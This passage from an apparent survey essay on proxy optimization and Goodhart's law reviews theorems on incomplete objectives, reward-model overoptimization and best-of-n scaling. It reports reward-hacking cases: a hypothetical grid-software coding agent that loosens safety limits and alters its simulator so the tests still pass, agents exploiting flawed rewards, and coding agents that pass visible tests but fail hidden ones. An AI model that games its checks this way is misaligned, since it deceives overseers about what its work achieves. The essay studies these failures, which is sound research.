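Maier and colleagues use these results to argue that developers should limit how far they optimize general-purpose AI. They say that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, and that no objective perfectly captures what people want. They add that nobody can know the tail of the error, because nobody can write down the true goal as a formula. They conclude that nobody can know in advance when more optimization will start to do harm, and that harm under continued optimization is "a plausible default".

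The formula x − x²/20 can be used to test the claim about location. Suppose a team knows the benefit has the form x − kx² but doesn't know k, and measures the benefit at x = 1 as 0.95, give or take 0.04. Then k is between 0.01 and 0.09, and the peak, at 1/(2k), could be anywhere from about 5.6 to 50, which is too wide a range to help much in deciding how much power is safe. With measurements ten times as precise, the range narrows to between 9.3 and 10.9. So the team can sometimes predict the breaking point quite well from safe observations, but only if it has excellent data and a curve that already bends in the safe range. If the benefit equals x up to 10 and then collapses, no measurement below 10 will reveal the collapse, however precise it is.

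People also don't need a formula for the goal to judge outcomes. Doctors can find the highest dose of a drug that patients tolerate by raising it in small steps, without a mathematical definition of health. Because this method involves approaching or slightly crossing the limit, it works only when harm shows up quickly and doctors can reverse it.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure tails in real reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One reward model's scores for 16,000 generated texts looked approximately normal, though its scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for text with an extreme score, and the highest score they found was 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary output. These results suggest light tails, but they caution that they couldn't search every possible text. The tail of the score is also only indirect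 evidence about the tail of the error.

Other researchers had found in earlier experiments that optimizing hard against small reward models lowered quality. That shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely happened because the errors depend on quality. If so, a developer who had measured only the tails of the error distribution would have been falsely reassured.

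Tests can also be far too small. El-Mhamdi and Hoang modeled a case in which both the goal and the error have power-law tails, but the error's tail is heavier. The harmful effect appeared only when selecting about one option in four million, so a trial with a few thousand options would have made the measure look excellent. In another case, their numerical calculations, which they warn may be unreliable, suggested that the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. If the calculations are right, a clear decline doesn't prove that all further optimization is harmful.

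Maier and colleagues are therefore right that success under ordinary conditions can't guarantee a safe limit, but the lack of a formula for the limit doesn't prove that nobody can estimate it. Their claim about the default is less well supported. It requires the error to have a heavier tail than the goal, which they inferred from the many ways a system's behaviour could go wrong and did not measure. They also treat the relative weight of the tails as the main factor in the outcome, which fits poorly with Majka and El-Mhamdi's finding that a lighter tail can make the goal fall faster. Finally, they propose stopping optimization early to leave a safety margin, but if the breaking point were impossible to locate, nobody could know whether a given margin was large enough.

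### Scientific forestry

German forestry is a famous human case of a simplified measure. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how officials in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony came to value forests mainly for timber revenue. Foresters developed careful methods for estimating how much wood a forest held and would yield, but their tables left out the grazing, food, medicines and raw materials that peasants depended on.

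While officials only counted trees, leaving things out of the count did little to the forest. But the state could also remake the forest to suit the count. Foresters replaced old mixed woodland with Norway spruce of the same age, planted in straight rows. The first crop grew very well, partly because it drew on rich soil the old forest had built up. The damage to the trees took about a century to show clearly. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Peasants lost out sooner, because the new forests gave them much less of what they had gathered in the old ones.

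The case resembles the extremal form because the first crop's success was a poor guide to later ones, and the causal form because the planting itself changed the soil. But the state did want timber, and its foresters were wrong about how to keep getting it, so the fall in yields isn't simply a case of a proxy diverging from what was intended. The peasants' losses fit the argument about imperfect objectives better. Even if yields had held up forever, the peasants would still have lost the other things they took from the forest, and the foresters' tables would have recorded a complete success.

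Scott thinks the worst disasters of state planning happen only when simplified measures are combined with great confidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state willing and able to impose its plans, and a society too weak to resist them. In terms of the five premises, the state's ability to impose its plans gives it more options, and a weak society can't stop it.

In *Smelling Like a Market* (2001), the anthropologist Fernando Coronil argued that Scott focused too much on the state and too little on the part that markets and capitalism play in such simplifications. Scott acknowledges in his introduction that large-scale capitalism also makes things uniform, but most of his cases are about states. If Coronil is right, a company with enough control over a forest could do the same damage. The yield figures compare later generations of spruce with earlier ones, so they don't show that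 the state would have got more timber by leaving the old forests alone.

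## When a small error in the objective produces a large loss

An objective can be accurate in everything it measures and still omit something people care about. The hospital's AI had an accurate figure for the average wait but no figure for the patients whom the tighter rule turned away. Such omissions are hard to avoid because people care about many things and can measure only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares the designers of AI systems to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. The paper models what an AI does with an incomplete objective when everything people care about draws on the same limited resources.

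### Resources move to whatever the objective counts

The model describes the state of the world with L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and more of any attribute is better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the AI a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The AI then changes the world gradually, always within the constraint, until the proxy can't go any higher.

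Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. Suppose the proxy omits community well-being, and well-being is still above its minimum. The AI can lower it slightly and use the freed part of the budget to increase an attribute the proxy includes. This raises the proxy, so the earlier state wasn't final. It's enough that well-being uses up something the AI can use elsewhere, even if the objective doesn't penalize well-being.

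This gives some support to the argument's third premise, that some new options score higher but leave people worse off. When attributes share resources, the AI can always score higher by taking resources from an attribute the objective leaves out, until none remain there. Whether this harms people depends on how much they needed what the AI took.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks content for a website's users. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and the total benefit is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to, so the designer has the system maximise A + B.

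To simplify the arithmetic, suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system keeps A equal to B and C equal to D. If A and B are both x, then C and D are both √(50 − x²).

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped, and the benefit rises from 16 to 20, the highest value the budget allows. It then falls back to 16 and ends at about 14.1, although the proxy rises the whole way. Each further increase in A reduces C by more. At x = 1, a small increase in A reduces C by only a seventh as much. At x = 5 it reduces C by the same amount, and at x = 7 by seven times as much. A system whose objective doesn't include C will keep increasing A regardless of how much this reduces C.

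A limit on how far the system may reallocate resources would have kept the gain, even with the same incomplete objective. If the designer had capped A and B at 5, the benefit would have stopped at 20. The cap wouldn't have to be exact, since any cap between 1 and 7 leaves people better off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a stricter limit, under which the AI must leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. They show that with a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In this example, however, fixing C and D at 7 leaves no budget to raise A + B above 2, so the benefit stays at 16. A reviewer raised another difficulty in the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) published by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The world also changes without the AI, so an AI that had to hold the height of an unmentioned tree constant would have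 to keep cutting it back.

### How large the loss can be

The fall from 16 to 14.1 is modest, and in this example small omissions cause small losses. If there were 100 equally important attributes and the objective left out one, complete optimization would still deliver 99.5 percent of the highest possible benefit. Lower floors wouldn't change this, because setting C to −3 uses as much of the budget as setting it to 3, so the system gains nothing by pushing C below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the example meets the conditions of their theorem about unlimited losses. However, their model requires that raising an attribute always uses more of the budget, and with squares, raising a negative attribute toward zero uses less.

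Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of the same model, uses a constraint that does. There are two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The benefit is x + y, and a state is affordable if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state within the budget has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32, for a total benefit of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness and the floor for beauty is zero, the AI drives beauty to 0 and happiness to 4.25. If the floor were −100 instead, the AI would drive beauty to −100, which would free only enough of the budget to raise happiness to 4.32. People would lose another 100 units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

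Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. For every level of benefit, however low, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are at least that good, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so continuing to push the world in one direction eventually exhausts the budget or takes the benefit below the chosen level. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy, any level of benefit and any unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute guarantees that complete optimization ends at or below that level. Conversely, if losses are always unlimited in this sense, every such set is compact.

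They also give a more intuitive sufficient condition. Roughly, each attribute's benefit and resource use must not depend on the other attributes, and each additional unit of an attribute must add less benefit relative to the resources it uses. The first few reductions in content diversity may then be worth making, but each further gain brings a greater loss.

The condition can also fail. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the benefit is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the AI gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to people. The AI drives x to its floor, as the first theorem predicts, and the lower that floor is, the better off people are.

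Neth makes two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies do harm. One is that the second theorem describes what would happen if floors were low enough, but doesn't show that any real floor is that low. In the example with happiness and beauty and a floor of zero, an AI that pursues the wrong objective as far as it can raises the benefit from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3. The other is that compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, yet a proxy can obviously do harm in a world that has a worst possible state.

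Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition holds if happiness and beauty both start at 3, but not if both start at 2. It is stricter than necessary, though. The ranking system that starts from a benefit of 16 doesn't meet it, because a website with no diversity could still reach 17.3 if it kept its community healthy. The system still does harm because it sacrifices both diversity and well-being.

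Actual Balance is often plausible. Neth imagines a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department might gain by accepting slightly less significant papers in return for many more, but if the papers lost all significance, no number of them would make up for it. Similarly, if an AI managing a city's budget left residents with no safe drinking water, no other gain would make up for it. The size of the loss therefore depends less on how many attributes an objective omits than on how bad the outcome is when an omitted attribute falls to its minimum.

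Neth also distinguishes two ways to measure the loss. Compared with the best feasible state, the ranking system loses 5.9 units of benefit (20 minus 14.1). This is what a perfect objective would be worth to the designer, who should measure diversity and well-being properly if doing so uses up less than 5.9 units. Compared with the start, the system loses 1.9 units, so never switching it on would have been better by that amount. An imperfect AI can fall far short of the best feasible state and still be worth using if it improves on the start.

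These results don't establish how quickly the loss occurs, because the theorems allow the AI to take any path to its final state. The ranking system might stay near 20 for years or pass that point in an afternoon.

The NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much the theorems add. One thought the results relied heavily on the assumption that more of everything is always better, and restated the second theorem as almost a truism, that moving arbitrarily far can do unlimited harm unless it's possible to move that far without doing unlimited harm. Another praised the paper for turning an informal worry into general conditions. A third rejected the set-up because it assumed an AI able to perform arbitrary tasks, which no system of the time could do. That objection has less force against today's general-purpose agents, but even a very capable agent may be unable to affect most of what people value.

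The model also treats power as the ability to move resources within a fixed budget. Power that enlarges the budget can have the opposite effect. In the ranking example, fully optimizing A + B gives a benefit of 14.1 with a budget of 100 and 20 with a budget of 200. A perfect objective could achieve at most 20 with a budget of 100. Greater power can therefore help people even under a badly incomplete objective, if the AI uses it to produce more and not just to take from what the objective ignores.

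### How much information a safe objective needs

An objective can be wrong even if it doesn't leave out whole attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) allows for any kind of error and examines how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe.

A consequentialist objective, in their sense, scores outcomes and ignores how the AI brought them about. Rewarding an AI for curing cancer is consequentialist, but rewarding it for taking the same actions as a human doctor is not, because that scores the actions directly. Developers have good reason to want a consequentialist objective, since it lets them reward a cure without knowing how to find one.

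In the model, the designer first gives the AI a proxy score for every possible outcome. The AI then learns how likely each policy (a complete way of behaving) is to lead to each outcome in its environment. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. A separate true score, between −1 and 1, measures how much people actually want each outcome.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or about what people want. An untrained neural network with random settings is a typical example, and a humanoid robot controlled by one would fall over and lie there. The *contemporary value* is the best average true score that any uninformed policy can achieve. It represents the situation before anyone has deployed a capable AI.

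For the other baseline, the AI knows its environment perfectly but maximises an objective that contains no information about what people want. The *primordial value* is the best average true score that this can produce. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value, because a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal could make the world unrecognisable, while the robot on the floor does much less damage.

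Performance is defined as catastrophic if the average true score falls below a safety threshold between these baselines. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of the word. If the contemporary value were 0.6 and the threshold were 0.5, an average of 0.49 would count as catastrophic. The score is also averaged over possible environments and preferences, so a catastrophic average doesn't mean that every case turns out badly.

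The main illustration is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to create this risk, because it would have trouble getting even one code change accepted.

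Theorem 1 says that an objective can keep the average true score at or above the threshold only if

bits of information ≥ (1/p) · d(v ‖ q)

The left side is the information that the proxy contains about what people want, and the designer has to communicate at least that much. On the right, v is the safety threshold. The baseline term, q, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true score when the AI maximises the same uninformed objective. The attainability, p, concerns the outcome that is easiest to bring about. It's the highest probability with which an AI that knows its environment could produce that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

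d(v ‖ q) = v · log2(v/q) + (1 − v) · log2((1 − v)/(1 − q))

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the KL factor is about 2.3 bits. If the easiest outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues use a toy case to explain why the two factors multiply. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and either attainable or not. Suppose each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable. The AI goes down the proxy's ranking and takes the first outcome it can attain. The designer can't know in advance which one that will be, so the proxy has to work as a contingency plan that provides safe fallbacks, not just one safe outcome.

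Suppose all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million boxes, and the AI must choose from one box picked at random. It takes the outcome in that box with the highest proxy score. To reach an average of 0.5, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half of the boxes. If only 1 percent of outcomes are safe, a random ranking would do this in about one box in a hundred. Doing so much better than chance takes an average of at least 2.3 bits per box, or at least 2.3 million bits in total.

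The result is less forbidding than it sounds. A message of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. If people supplied the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice would provide at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 2.3 million choices. That's expensive but not out of the question. (The theorem gives a minimum, so an objective with that much information could still be unsafe.)

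Marklund and colleagues argue that the true requirement is prohibitive. For the coding agent, an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. The contingency plan might then need millions or billions of such records. But the KL factor measures the information needed to single out *some* safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to write one out in full. The factor also grows slowly as the baseline term shrinks, from 2.3 bits at 0.01 to about 9 at one in a million. It would reach a terabyte only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. Perhaps they are, since nearly every conceivable string of logs is gibberish, but Marklund and colleagues don't estimate how rare.

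### Knowledge and reach have different effects

The bound falls as outcomes become easier to attain. Raising the attainability from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers the bound from 2.3 million bits to 2,300. If the AI could bring about some outcome with certainty in every environment, the bound would be 2.3 bits. In the toy case, this is because an AI that could produce any outcome at will would always choose the one it ranks highest, so the designer would only have to put a safe outcome at the top of the ranking.

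A lower minimum means that the theorem no longer shows that safe objectives are hard to write, not that they become easier to write as an AI's reach grows. But unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where lower floors let the AI take more, the theorem can't directly support the claim that wider reach does harm.

Under its assumptions, Theorem 1 shows that competence can be dangerous in an uncertain environment. After the designer has fixed the objective, the AI learns what it can achieve and uses that knowledge to pursue scores the designer had no reason to check. This knowledge is part of capability, but the theorem doesn't predict what happens if a company gives administrator rights to an AI without making it better informed.

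### What the results assume

Theorem 1 assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning people's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Knowing that people accept a year with three short outages would give no hint about whether they accept an otherwise identical year with four. Real preferences over similar outcomes are related, and a developer who trains a reward model on human choices relies on the model to generalise from one case to similar ones.

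Marklund and colleagues address this in Theorem 2 by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group share a true score, and scores are independent across groups, so the AI can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all beyond it. The bound has the same form as before, except that p is now the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this may help very little. If chance plays no part in the environment, and similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, then a group is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, and the bound would still be in the millions.

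That reply depends on similar outcomes being attainable together. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, and each has a one in a million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. The AI then has about a one in a thousand chance of being able to reach at least one of them, and the bound falls to 2,300 bits. A group as broad as "the lights stayed on and nobody was hurt" would presumably be much easier to reach. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such exact groups are unlikely to exist, and they leave other forms of generalization to future work. They nevertheless claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces, which is more than the theorems establish.

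They also assume that people's preferences are independent of which outcomes the AI can attain. This is doubtful too, because people mostly base their wishes on what they have known to be possible.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, lowering an attribute that the objective doesn't mention always frees resources, so the AI never loses anything by doing it. On a real website, unhappy users might leave, which would reduce ad revenue. The system would then have a reason to keep the community reasonably healthy even though its objective doesn't mention well-being. Such connections can protect people, but only as long as protecting them serves the objective. If addicted users could bring in as much revenue as contented ones, the system would have no reason to keep users contented.

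Both main results also keep the objective fixed, although people can often revise it once they see what the AI does. Both assume that the AI keeps optimising until it can't score any higher. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system might behave as though it were maximising something while in use, but it isn't doing so explicitly. Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, shows that a sufficiently constrained AI can do better than the contemporary value with very little information about what people want.

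### Two claims about dangerous levels of power

People sometimes sum up results like these by saying that a wrong objective becomes disastrous once an AI is powerful enough. The post *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* points out that such a sentence can mean either of two things, depending on the order of its quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"):

1. For every wrong objective, there is a level of optimization that makes it disastrous.
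2. There is one level of optimization that makes every wrong objective disastrous.

The formula from the last section, x − kx², shows the difference if k is the size of the error. People end up worse off than with no AI once x is greater than 1/k, which was 20 in that section's table and would be 1,000 if k were 0.001. Every error has its own dangerous level, so the first claim is true here. The second is false because, for any level, some errors are small enough to be harmless at that level. It would be true if errors had a minimum size. For example, if k could never be less than 0.01, every objective would do harm at any level above 100.

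The two claims lead to different policies. If the second were true, a government could try to find the dangerous level and forbid everyone from exceeding it. If only the first is true, developers with better objectives can safely use more power, and in this example halving the error doubles the safe range. Both policies require an estimate of the level, which neither claim provides.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem resembles the first claim, since the floor that guarantees a given loss can differ between proxies. Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues is closer to the second, because it covers all objectives with too little information at once. However, the level in that theorem is perfect knowledge of the environment combined with perfect maximization.

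*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) studies the most extreme version of the first claim, that almost any goal (with exceptions such as switching off immediately) would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. The paper takes no position on whether this is true. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, an overview of several posts on the subject, points out that someone could accept the claim and still think AI poses little danger, because optimization that strong might be impossible in practice.

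Kovarik and colleagues ask instead what a model would need to test the argument for extinction. They compare this argument to one that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't test that argument, however accurate it is in other ways. For extinction, they conclude that a model can't treat things like happiness or harm as basic ingredients, because part of the argument is that such things are hard to define. The AI must be able to take apart almost anything in the model's world, and some outcomes must represent extinction. The model must also include at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents the AI can influence or facts the designer doesn't know. In their example, a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle wipes away the chalk.

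Neither formal model passes this test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat well-being as one of the basic numbers, and their AI can't alter its budget or build a helper. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer doesn't know the environment, which is one of the required ways around restrictions, but outcomes have no parts for an AI to take apart. The theorems can therefore show that incomplete objectives sometimes cause severe losses, but they don't establish whether those objectives would cause extinction.

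Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the required features would be too complicated for anyone to solve. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, so they suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction even if it is real. The lack of proof of this risk would then be weak evidence of safety. Researchers can study less extreme failures without risking extinction by giving a weak system a flawed objective and measuring what happens as they increase the optimization pressure.

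## Experiments that widen the search and keep the objective fixed

A clean test of the argument would give an AI more options while keeping its objective and everything else fixed. Most experiments on learning systems can't do this, because the training that makes a system more capable also changes its tendencies. Best-of-n sampling comes close. A language model, without further training, writes n answers to the same question, a proxy scores them, and the program keeps the answer with the highest score. When n is 1, the proxy has no influence. When n rises from 10 to 1,000, the program chooses from a hundred times as many answers, while the model and the proxy stay the same.

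*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes best-of-n as perhaps the most widely used way to align a model's answers without further training. Raising n widens the search without giving the AI more authority. The model could have written any of the answers on its first attempt, though some would have been very unlikely.

### Selecting answers with a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the study that most later work builds on. It used a fixed reward model with 6 billion weights, called the gold model, in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the study used 90 percent of those choices to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. A language model with 1.2 billion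 weights then wrote answers, a proxy picked one, and the gold model's score for that answer counted as its true quality.

One of the questions was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water?

| Number of answers (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
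| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The program returns the right answer when it chooses from 10 answers, but returns "a tornado" when it chooses from 100, because the proxy, which had only 12 million weights, scores that answer higher. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring "a pothole" above "a sponge". Results on single questions are erratic, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. As the number of answers, n, grows, the average gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

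Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by how far selection moves the answers away from what the model would ordinarily write. They used the KL divergence, which for best-of-n has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If an answer beats a share u of the model's possible answers on the proxy, it is n·u^(n−1) times as likely to be the best of n attempts as to be the result of a single attempt. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning answers, which gives the formula. For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91 and (n − 1)/n is 0.999, so the divergence is 5.91 nats.

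If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold score fits the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the harm builds up. This is the same kind of curve as x − x²/20, the earlier example of a proxy that fails at the extremes. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. But doubling the distance takes far more than twice as many answers. The following table shows an invented case in which the peak comes at 100 answers.

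| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 56% |
| 5.2 million | 14.5 | 3.80 | 0% |

Selection can go too far, but on this curve only a very large amount of it would leave people worse off than no selection. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

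They also applied pressure through reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time along the curve

R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

By this formula, the gain peaks where log d equals α/β − 1 and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL terms than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so the same distance can mean different amounts of pressure under different methods. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A parabola in d fitted those results about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

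The decline shows that the proxies' errors weren't independent and normally distributed, because with such errors the gold score would have kept rising, as in the earlier example with 1,000 options. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a similar explanation for failures at large n, where selection finds unusual answers that the proxy's training data covered poorly. Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors could also undo the gain.

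An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this curve. A larger n does no harm if the proxy still ranks the answers correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible results of stronger selection: true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or start falling immediately.

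### How much better proxies help

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger proxies could withstand more optimization. More feedback also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

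Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of feedback with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion weights and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the n at which each proxy produced its highest average gold score. With M comparisons, this peak was close to

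a + b·√(log M)

where a and b are constants. For the smallest proxy, the formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak. A formula with log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, but one with M itself managed only 57.1 percent. More feedback therefore raises the peak slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons takes 500 times as much feedback but increases √(log M) by only 40 percent.

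Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified model in which true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log(pM), only more feedback can raise the limit. The paper suggests setting K at about log(pM), which for best-of-n lets n grow roughly in proportion to M. The theorem doesn't imply that true quality must fall beyond that point, since it would level off with a proxy that made the best possible use of its feedback.

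Larger proxies are not always more robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit weaknesses in reward models. On average, the models rated the good answer higher between 68 and 84 percent of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion weights, did worse on most kinds of exploit than some models with 3 or 8 billion. The models came from different developers and were trained in different ways, whereas Gao and colleagues varied size within one family.

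A proxy can also be more accurate on ordinary examples but less useful under optimization pressure. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories. Each model wrote pairs of stories, a judge picked the better story in each pair, and training made the model more likely to write stories like the winner. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only a verdict. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger gold judge. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge.

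In one comparison, both the judge and the writer had 4 billion weights. With a trained reasoning judge, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the 460th training step. With a reasoning judge that lacked that training, the writer's rating was 542 at the same step. With a trained verdict-only judge, the writer's rating peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues used different training methods for the two kinds of judge, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the worse result.

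### More capable agents with a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied agents that controlled cars, set COVID restrictions, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played the Atari game Riverraid, all in simulation. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and trained agents on them, varying the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of a hundred or more. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their information.

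The true reward fell with larger networks in five of the nine cases. In four of these, the agent's behavior changed suddenly at a certain network size. One agent controlled a car that was trying to join a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks slowed the other cars slightly and merged. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway drive faster. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived.

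In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated, though usually less so for the fully trained agent than early in training. This is consistent with training taking the agent into situations where the two rewards differ more. Sudden changes also mean that good results with small networks are a poor guide to how larger ones will behave. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. One detector scored 88.9 percent on a traffic task but 45.2 percent on the COVID task, where guessing would score 50 percent.

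More capability did no harm in some tasks. When Riverraid agents earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start. Whether an outcome counts as bad can also depend on the choice of true reward. Larger networks kept the diabetic patient safer but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they assumed a patient with little money, whose true goal was the lowest total cost, but a patient who cared mainly about health would have preferred the larger network.

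In the experiment most like widening an option set, Pan and colleagues varied how precisely a driving agent could set its acceleration by rounding each choice to the nearest multiple of some step size. Halving the step keeps every old choice and adds new ones between them, just as A' contains A in the earlier proof. With finer steps and the same network size, the true reward fell but the flawed reward stayed about the same, so the result doesn't closely match the case where an AI moves to a new option because it scores higher. The agents may instead have been choosing among options with nearly the same flawed reward.

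Best-of-n is a better test than these experiments of whether an AI's conduct can worsen while its values stay the same. In the experiments, the designers' reward stays fixed, but a larger network or longer training produces a different agent, which may learn different aims. The same is true of Raychev and colleagues' story writers and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues also found a different effect of capability than Pan and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues optimized answer-writing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights against the same proxy. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimization, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. They tested only two sizes, so the result doesn't rule out a sudden change in a much larger model.

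### Reward hacking in recent models

A system is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in coding agents, which write and revise software with little supervision. Its 30 tasks ranged from building a small file reader to building a whole operating system. The agent could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The measure was the share of visible tests the software passed minus the share of hidden tests.

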